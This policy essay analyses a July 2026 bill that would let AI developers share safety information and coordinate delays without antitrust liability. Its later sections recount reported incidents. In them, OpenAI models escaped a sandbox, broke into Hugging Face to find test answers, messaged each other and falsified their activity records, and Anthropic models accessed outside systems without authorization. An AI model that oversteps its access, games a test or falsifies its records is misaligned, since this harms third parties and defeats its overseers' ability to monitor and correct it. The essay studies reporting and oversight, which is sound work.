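Two or more "non-Federal entities" could exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk. "Non-Federal entities" is a term from the 2015 Act and includes startups and nonprofits as well as the largest developers. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one company could lend another a program that detects copying.

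The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The 2015 Act requires a cybersecurity purpose, but not an exclusive one. The bill defines "exclusive" loosely enough to let "an insubstantial part" of the action serve other purposes.

It is hard to know how a court would measure that part. Suppose Google sends Anthropic a list of accounts that it suspects of copying Gemini for a Chinese company. Google wants both to keep its model's abilities out of China and to keep its customers. Its lawyers could argue that it sent the list only for security and that any extra revenue was a side effect. A plaintiff's lawyers would request Google executives' emails about lost sales as evidence of a commercial motive.

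A company that receives information must use it to address covered risks and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. Anthropic might let only its security staff see Google's list and keep a record of who opened it. That would be harder at a startup with twelve employees, where the engineer who blocks copiers may also decide which customers to pursue. Because the controls need only be "reasonable," a judge could expect less of a small company, but the startup would not know how much less.

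The bill's permission to share does not cover price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 Act excludes all of these, as well as exchanges of customer lists and plans for future competition. The bill could hardly have kept those last two exclusions, because a list of accounts suspected of copying is a customer list, and a warning about an unreleased model reveals a company's plans.

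If someone sues a company, the exemption is an affirmative defense, so the company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose.

### Compared with the 2015 Act

| | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Information and assistance about six AI risks |
| Purpose | A cybersecurity purpose | Reducing or studying a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part for anything else |
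| Laws it lifts | Any law that conflicts with the permission to share | Antitrust law only |
| If someone sues over sharing | The court must promptly dismiss the case | The company must prove its defense |
| Personal information | The company must remove what it knows to be unrelated | No rule |
| Channel to the government | DHS, through AIS and other routes | None |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Indicators and defensive measures shared with the government | Notices of a joint delay or limit |
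| Privilege and trade secrets | Not waived by sharing with the federal government | No protection |
| Limit on use by regulators | Applies to shared indicators and defensive measures | Applies only to notices of a joint delay or limit |
| Agreements to delay or limit a product | Not covered | Allowed after notice to the Justice Department |
| Expiration date | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | None |

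The bill has no rule about personal information because it doesn't override any privacy law. Suppose a developer wants to show a competitor the messages of a man who keeps asking how to make a nerve agent. The bill would remove the developer's antitrust worry, which was probably its smallest, but the developer would still have to consider the Stored Communications Act, its own privacy policy and its contracts.

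The bill would do even less for a developer that wants to warn the government. Sen. Adam Schiff's office named several bodies through which companies could coordinate, including the Commerce Department's CAISI, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the FMF, but the bill's text doesn't mention any of them. Two companies that exchanged warnings at a CAISI meeting would have their antitrust exemption, but they would get no new protection against CAISI releasing what they said or a regulator using it. Chris Meserole of the FMF had asked Congress to clarify the rules on public access, but the bill does so only for notices of a joint delay or limit.

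It also defines antitrust law and who can take part by reference to the 2015 Act, which keeps expiring. A court would probably still apply those definitions during a lapse, but Congress could avoid the question by writing them out in full.

### Agreeing to wait

Under the bill, competitors could agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, but only if their sole purpose was to reduce covered risks. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

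Agreements on delays carry the most antitrust risk today, and they are also the part of the bill that its sponsors advertise least. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) lists the bill's key provisions without mentioning delays.

The companies would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply. Merger law usually gives officials 30 days to examine a large deal before it closes, but the bill includes no review period for a delay. It also sets no limit on how long a delay can last, and the companies would not have to report that the danger had passed.

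Banks's office also described the bill as explicitly prohibiting price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. In the text, those prohibitions apply only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. An agreement to fix prices would still not be exempt, because it is not a way of limiting AI to reduce a risk. It is less clear whether a boycott would be. If three developers agree to close the accounts of a reseller they suspect of helping others copy their models, they are arguably limiting the "use" of those models. They could notify the Justice Department and claim the exemption, and the reseller would reply that Congress never meant to allow boycotts. The bill's sponsors should decide which reading they want, because joint blocking is one of the most likely responses to distillation.

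### A 60-day delay

Suppose developer A tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. A's head of safety calls her counterpart at developer B, whose engineers run the same test on their own new model and get the same result. Each company thinks it needs about two months to build a working filter, but neither wants to delay its release alone and lose customers to the other.

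The bill would protect the phone call because it is an exchange of information about a biological weapon. Each company lets only its safety staff see the other's test results, to satisfy the rule on internal controls.

The companies then write to the Antitrust Division, identifying the biological risk and the two models and proposing that neither company release its model for 60 days. They can begin the pause as soon as they have sent the letter. Customers do not learn of the agreement, because the Justice Department must keep the letter from the public.

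On day 40, both filters work. B asks A to keep waiting anyway because B's marketing campaign is not ready. If A agrees, the last 20 days of the 60-day delay serve a commercial purpose. A third of the delay is hard to call insubstantial, so the companies could lose their exemption.

Suppose A refuses and both release their models on day 41. A customer finds out about the delay and sues, saying it had to keep paying for an inferior model. A and B would have to prove why they waited. They have the test results, the letter and the engineers' schedules, and they stopped early, so they would probably win. But they would first have to hand over many emails, including B's request to wait for its marketing campaign.

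The Justice Department could also have asked a court for an injunction during the delay. It would win if the conduct violated antitrust law and the companies failed to prove their purpose. Even if they proved it, the court could stop an otherwise illegal delay if the department showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, officials might show that A's model was finding flaws in hospital software that defenders urgently needed to fix.

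### Would it license a cartel?

Critics of the AI companies fear that the largest developers would agree to slow down to save money and claim they were doing it for safety. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the companies sincerely want more safety regulation, since they are also seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limits on development. He was speaking in September about the companies' broader request, not this bill, but the bill's delay clause would legalize some agreements of that kind.

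A Just Security article by people who helped shape the bill considers abuse highly unlikely because of the safeguards. Some of these are strong. Companies planning a sham delay would have to describe it in advance to the officials best placed to sue them. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and could collect three times their losses if the companies failed to prove their purpose. An unreported pact would have no exemption. The defendants in *Buist v. Anthropic* could not use the bill to excuse the alleged slowdown unless they had given notice first, and the bill does not apply retroactively.

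Competition would also discourage short sham delays. Meserole put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months, so a 60-day delay would use up a third to a half of it. A and B would lose customers to any American rival that had not joined. A delay would be much more profitable if every leading developer took part, and the bill does not limit how many can.

The bill's main weakness is that it ignores harm to competition once the companies have proved their purpose. If a sincere delay cost customers billions of dollars and only slightly reduced the risk of a biological attack, the Justice Department could not stop it for that reason. An earlier version of the exemption, which Latta proposed in June, was stricter. Under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), companies would have lost their protection if the attorney general or the FTC determined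 that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

| | Latta's June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a delay | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| What the companies can do | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI | Coordinate or enter into agreements to do so |
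| Harm to competition | Can cost the companies their exemption | Not a ground for an injunction if they prove their purpose |
| Who decides that the exemption fails | Either agency can determine it | A court |

The July version gives companies more certainty because officials could no longer cancel the exemption on their own. It also removes the FTC, whose chairman is the best-known skeptic, from the review of delays.

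The most likely abuse is probably a long delay among all the leading developers that begins sincerely but continues because the companies find it comfortable. They could cite a real danger, and the public might not know about the delay. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a 60- or 90-day limit, requiring a new notice for each extension, and requiring publication once the delay ended. Publication would have to omit details that could help someone build a weapon.

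Congress could also let AI developers share information without letting them delay new models together. This would answer most of the cartel objection, and developers could still compare suspicious accounts. But it would give up joint delays, which Just Security describes as a possible way to slow Chinese copying.

### Would it persuade a cautious lawyer?

The bill lacks the 2015 Act's order to dismiss lawsuits promptly. A company's purpose is a question of fact, so a judge could rarely decide it before both sides had gathered evidence. This matters more than the bill's burden of proof. That burden could add to lawyers' caution, which the bill is supposed to reduce, but courts usually make companies prove that a statutory exemption applies to them anyway.

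A rough calculation shows which decisions the bill might change. Suppose defending an antitrust case costs $20 million and losing one costs $2 billion. Suppose also that the exemption makes losing one-tenth as likely but does not affect the chance of a lawsuit. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Chance of a lawsuit | Chance of losing it today | Chance of losing it under the bill | Expected cost today | Expected cost under the bill |
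|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning a rival about malware | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | $40,000 | $22,000 |
| Joint 60-day delay | 1 in 10 | 30% | 3% | $62 million | $8 million |

The expected cost is the chance of a lawsuit times the sum of the legal fees and the likely damages. The delay's expected cost today is 10 percent of $620 million, or $62 million. The bill would cut the delay's expected cost by 87 percent but the warning's by only 45 percent, because most of the warning's remaining cost is legal fees. If Congress added a prompt-dismissal rule that cut the fees to $1 million, the warning's expected cost would fall to $3,000.

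The bill would help most with joint delays, where antitrust risk is greatest, and least with routine warnings, which carry little of that risk today. Companies' lawyers would still worry about the purpose test, because a delay almost always has commercial effects and someone at the company will probably have written about them.

Even a weak exemption might affect companies that use antitrust law as an excuse not to share information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The bill would not remove all the legal risk, but a security chief who wanted to warn a competitor could show their own company's lawyers a statute written for that purpose, which might persuade the lawyers to approve the warning.

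### Supporters and prospects

The bill's supporters are unusually varied. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, have endorsed it. So have the America First Policy Institute, a group close to President Trump, and two technology trade associations. Autumn Dorsey of the conservative Heritage Foundation praised it as a defense against Chinese espionage. Gale Slater of American Compass, a think tank that often criticizes big companies, acknowledged that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was well crafted to limit that harm.

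Google is the only leading AI developer on the published list of endorsers. The others do not necessarily oppose the bill, and some may prefer to stay quiet while they face an antitrust lawsuit.

Health-ISAC has also endorsed it, arguing that earlier warnings would protect hospitals. The benefit to hospitals would be mostly indirect. AI developers and hospitals do not compete, so antitrust law has never given them much reason not to warn each other.

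The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed Banks as the Senate bill's only cosponsor and nine cosponsors for the House version, five Republicans and four Democrats. Neither bill is publicly known to have advanced since it was introduced. If they aren't enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

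The annual defense bill offered a faster way to pass the exemption, and Latta wrote his June amendment for it. But the House could vote only on amendments printed in the House Rules Committee's report, and Latta's is not among the floor amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The House passed the defense bill on July 22, apparently without the exemption, and Latta introduced the separate bill the next day.

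Senators tried the same route. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether the provision survived later negotiations. The politics have become harder since July because the Trump administration accused the companies of "moat-digging" when they requested a much broader exemption, as Law360 reported.

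### Other ways to write the law

Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow temporary pauses, instead of creating a separate exemption. If the amended act kept its current rules, the agencies would publish A and B's notice, a court would judge the delay under the rule of reason, and the companies would owe only actual damages if they lost.

This answers the cartel objection better than the July bill does, because a judge could still reject a sincere delay that did too much harm to competition. For the same reason, it gives the companies less certainty. Courts also give public safety little weight under the rule of reason. Unless Congress told them to count it, A and B might lose despite having a good reason to wait.

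States might be able to act without Congress. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has allowed states to replace competition with regulation. Private companies are immune from federal antitrust law under this doctrine only if the state has clearly adopted such a policy and actively supervises what they do.

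A state that authorized joint delays would therefore need officials who could judge whether a model's dangers justified a delay, and few states have such officials. The July bill requires much less supervision, since the Justice Department only has to receive a letter. Congress can set a lower standard for federal law than the Court has set for states, but the comparison gives critics of the bill a good argument for adding a proper review.

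Neither approach would help much with reporting a customer who wants a nerve agent, because the main obstacles are privacy law and contracts. Congress could address those by creating a safe harbor for members of an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), which the government has planned but apparently not opened. Members could register with the government each year, as banks do before they share suspicions about money laundering. The law would then protect them when they reported a suspect to the center or another member, even if a contract or the Stored Communications Act would otherwise forbid it.

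A center could also record who contributes, which would make it harder for companies to take warnings without giving any. But it would risk accumulating files on people who had only asked an alarming question, so it would need tight limits on what members could send and how long it could keep that information, and a way for customers to correct mistakes. The center would not replace the July bill's delay clause, because a protected place to share warnings does not make it legal for competitors to hold back their products.

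Several of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November distrusted any exemption written by Congress. One thought technological change could soon make the rules obsolete, and another thought a single exemption for every situation was unlikely to be coherent. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, which would avoid the antitrust problem and take the decision away from companies that might profit from waiting.

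A general AI law could include both regulation and a safe harbor for sharing. One candidate is the draft Great American AI Act, which the Washington Examiner discusses in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safe harbor in a larger bill would depend on agreement about much more than sharing. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

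## Could such a law bring out reports of dangerous model behavior?

A law like the July 2026 bill would probably bring out few reports of dangerous model behavior that developers would otherwise keep secret. It would remove the antitrust risk of telling a competitor about a model's dangerous behavior, but a developer has stronger reasons to keep quiet about a fault in its own product. Laws that require reports have not solved this problem either. California officials decided that their state's law did not cover the most serious known case, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

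### A fault in the company's own product

A developer may be about to sell a model when it finds that the model deceived its testers. If it reports the deception, customers could leave, outsiders harmed by the model could sue, and regulators could ask why the developer had not noticed earlier.

The finding is also harder to pass on than a cyber threat indicator. A firewall can block a malicious address seconds after receiving it, but software can't automatically apply a warning that a model cheats when its task looks impossible. Another developer needs to know how the model was trained and what instructions it had, and then has to test its own models for the same tendency.

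The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes what an investigation of such an incident should establish, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Investigators should find out which models took part and under what safeguards, whether the models deceived anyone, and whether a particular round of training had rewarded the behavior. They would need to run the models themselves, read full transcripts and interview staff, which METR acknowledges could take weeks or months.

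### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and when

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and put the models in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct route to the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

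| Date in 2026 | Who was informed | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 or thereabouts | One team inside OpenAI | AI agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security responders | Agents were probing the research network; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 6 | JFrog, which makes the software | Agents had found a flaw in it (a different one from the flaw they used two days later) |
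| July 16 | The public, from Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| July 20 | Hugging Face, from OpenAI | OpenAI's models were probably responsible |
| July 21 | The public, from OpenAI | The same |

Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it went public about the attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were to blame. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

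The two companies connected their cases on July 20 by comparing stolen credentials, a server name and an outside account that appeared in both sets of records. These are ordinary cyber threat indicators, so the 2015 Act, which was then in force, could have protected the exchange. There is no published account of whether either company relied on it.

The warning about the agents' behavior in May and June might have prevented the break-in, but it did not get far even within OpenAI. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A safe harbor would not have helped, because a company cannot warn others about something its own leaders have not understood. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response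 playbooks third among AI security projects for cost-effectiveness and better information sharing sixth.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in the review, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic notified its testing partner and tried to reach the three organizations on July 27, then disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. Neither of the first two organizations it reached had noticed the access.

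Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Meta soon disclosed incidents of its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is good evidence that one company's report can help others find problems, although Anthropic's report was public, not a private message between competitors.

The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic do not establish that developers will report bad behavior without legal protection. OpenAI's is weak evidence, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was tracing it. Anthropic's is stronger, because its victims might never have found out. But Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI had taken most of the bad publicity, and could present them as less alarming. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a further case from May in which OpenAI agents reportedly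 hijacked a German website, which the public learned about from Reuters.

### What an antitrust exemption leaves in place

The July bill counts a substantial loss of human control over an AI system as a covered risk, so developers could discuss such incidents without breaking antitrust law. The next table compares that exemption with a broader law that would extend all the 2015 Act's protections to reports about a model's behavior.

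| Reason to stay silent | With an antitrust exemption | With all the 2015 Act's protections |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may allege collusion with a competitor | Mostly removed | Removed |
| The victim may sue over the break-in | Remains | Remains |
| A plaintiff may use the report as evidence | Remains | Remains |
| A regulator may open a case based on the report | Remains | Reduced |
| A journalist may obtain the report from an agency | Remains | Removed |
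| Customers may leave if they find out | Remains | Remains |
| Explaining the behavior takes weeks of staff time | Remains | Remains |

An exemption would still have some uses. After the July break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped their hacking tests. The bill would have let several developers agree that none would resume testing until all had secured their sandboxes. Developers could also compare methods for catching a model that hides its abilities. But in both cases, the companies would already know about the problem and want to discuss it.

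An exemption does not make a company look for dangerous behavior if it prefers not to. The law firm Lowenstein observes that the records needed to establish what an AI agent did may belong to the company that caused the harm, and that the company may not examine them unless someone outside prompts it to. A developer can avoid creating evidence of what it knew by not reading its transcripts closely, and can then truthfully say that it found nothing.

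### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

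The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press leak and say they acted within the working norms of the time. They worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly.

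Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs rules about what its staff send to outsiders, and an evaluator may not need every confidential detail. But even if OpenAI was justified, other employees may now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, especially if they don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

Neither the 2015 Act nor the July bill would settle a dispute like this, because they protect a company that decides to share information but don't say when an employee may share it against the company's wishes. California's AI law protects some whistleblowers, but mainly when they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A message to a private evaluator would probably not qualify.

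### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" identically.

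The definition has four parts. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

Lawyers could argue about each condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would attack a real company. They thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. In July they also could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

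On August 10, an official from the governor's emergency services office told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. About two weeks later, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published findings that included evidence that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. This evidence considerably strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

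The order of events shows a flaw in the law. OpenAI's duty to report depended on facts that emerged only from a long investigation, but a report is supposed to tell officials when to ask for an investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring companies to report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a security failure. To limit the burden, they would let companies send a short notice first and the details later, and report less urgent cases periodically. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to assess carelessly.

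Even a report that met the threshold would not immediately become public. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center invites developers to submit reports confidentially, and SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI's leaders had opposed an earlier bill that would have required outside audits and was vetoed in 2024.

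### Reporting in Europe and under CIRCIA

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and calls for a first report on them within five days.

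The code would therefore fit the Hugging Face case much better than SB 53 does. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking. The Commission could reply that breaking into another company's servers goes beyond testing.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the agency CISA within 72 hours. A pending rule will determine whether AI developers have to comply. Companies report what happened to their own systems, so Hugging Face might report the break-in and OpenAI might report the damage to its research network, but neither would have to explain why a model attacked.

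CIRCIA is more useful as a model for protecting a report once a company has made one. Regulators generally cannot use the report to bring a case against the company. Plaintiffs cannot use it as evidence or demand the drafts, which is more protection than the 2015 Act gives. Regulators and plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts. For example, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI and ask for its server logs, but it could not use OpenAI's report to the government as evidence.

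A company that ignores the duty to report can receive a subpoena, and information it gives only in response to the subpoena can lead to enforcement. This gives companies a reason to report promptly.

### How aviation collects near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

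The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has run the system since 1976. When a pilot reports a mistake, NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and adds the report to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

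In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes whether or not the airline agrees, and publishes its findings. The law bars plaintiffs from using the board's conclusions in a suit for damages, but they can gather the facts themselves.

METR already does some of what NASA does. In May 2026 it published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their best internal models and a lot of confidential information, although no safe harbor protected them. This is the best evidence that developers will discuss their models' faults with an outsider they trust.

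METR has much less power than the safety board, though. Its investigators and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They had to make sense of more than 70,000 messages between agents. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen odd behavior in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the engagement. An investigator who needs the company's permission may therefore have to leave the managers' actions out of an account of what the models did.

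Confidentiality would also be harder to keep in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, so a report without names protects its author. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so many readers could guess which one had written an anonymous report about a model unusually good at hacking.

### Reporting a danger before it causes harm

A developer could also tell the government about worrying abilities before an incident. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose that developers break each dangerous ability into earlier, less dangerous steps. Developers would agree on how close each step is to a "red line", a level of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer would inform a government AI safety institute when its tests first found one of these steps. The institute would protect the information more strictly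 as the model got closer to the line, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with equivalent bodies abroad.

Their review of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had endorsed found none that required disclosure before a model's release. OpenAI, for example, published its safety report on GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model. Practice has improved somewhat since. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability and that the company had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI chose when to announce this and how much to say.

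The proposal might have helped in May, when agents first passed each other messages and found ways onto the internet. A developer could have described these as early steps toward a coordinated attack, and an institute could have asked other developers whether they had seen the same thing. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognize the danger. The proposal also concentrates on models' capabilities, and the surprise at Hugging Face was partly about what the models chose to do.

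### Should regulators be able to use the reports?

The 2015 Act bars regulators from using shared indicators against a company's lawful activities. Extending that rule to reports about models would encourage candor, but it could also keep a dangerous fault from the people it affects. Existing systems strike the balance in different ways:

| System | Must the company report? | Can regulators use the report against it? | What the public sees |
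|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | No | Generally not | Usually nothing |
| SB 53 | Yes, for critical safety incidents | Yes | Anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for serious incidents | Yes | Little, because of confidentiality rules |
| CIRCIA, once the rule takes effect | Yes, for substantial cyber incidents | Generally not | Anonymized summaries |
| NASA's aviation reports | No | Not unless they concern an accident or crime | Reports without names |

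The argument for a ban is that developers are currently worse off if they disclose problems than if they stay silent. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than companies that don't. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded OpenAI's records. Officials had good reason to ask questions, but their response might lead another developer to keep a similar incident secret.

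Aviation also shows how protection can go wrong, since a company can report a danger without ending it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It reported this under a program that generally spares companies a fine if they fix a violation promptly. Southwest kept flying passengers on the planes for about another week, with an FAA supervisor's consent, when they should have been grounded. The public found out a year later, after two FAA inspectors had gone to Congress, and the FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

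Secrecy could do more harm under an AI law than it does under the 2015 Act. A company that shares an indicator is usually the victim of the attack. When a model breaks into someone else's system, the developer may be the only one that knows, as Anthropic was for several days in July. If a developer could satisfy the law with a secret report that no regulator could use, the victims might never learn that they need to change their passwords.

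Congress could reduce this danger by treating near misses and break-ins differently, as aviation does with near misses and crashes. A developer whose model tried and failed to leave its sandbox could report confidentially to a body with no enforcement powers. If a model broke into another organization's systems, the developer would have to tell the victim at once and accept an outside investigation, with a public report that left out details useful to attackers. CIRCIA's rule could apply in both cases, so nobody could use the developer's report against it, but anyone could still investigate the facts. A developer that continued a test it had reported as unsafe would lose the protection.

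Companies would have an incentive to call every incident a near miss. The line between the two should therefore depend on something a developer can check in its network records, such as whether a model entered a computer outside the company without permission. California's law instead requires someone to decide whether the model was being deceptive.
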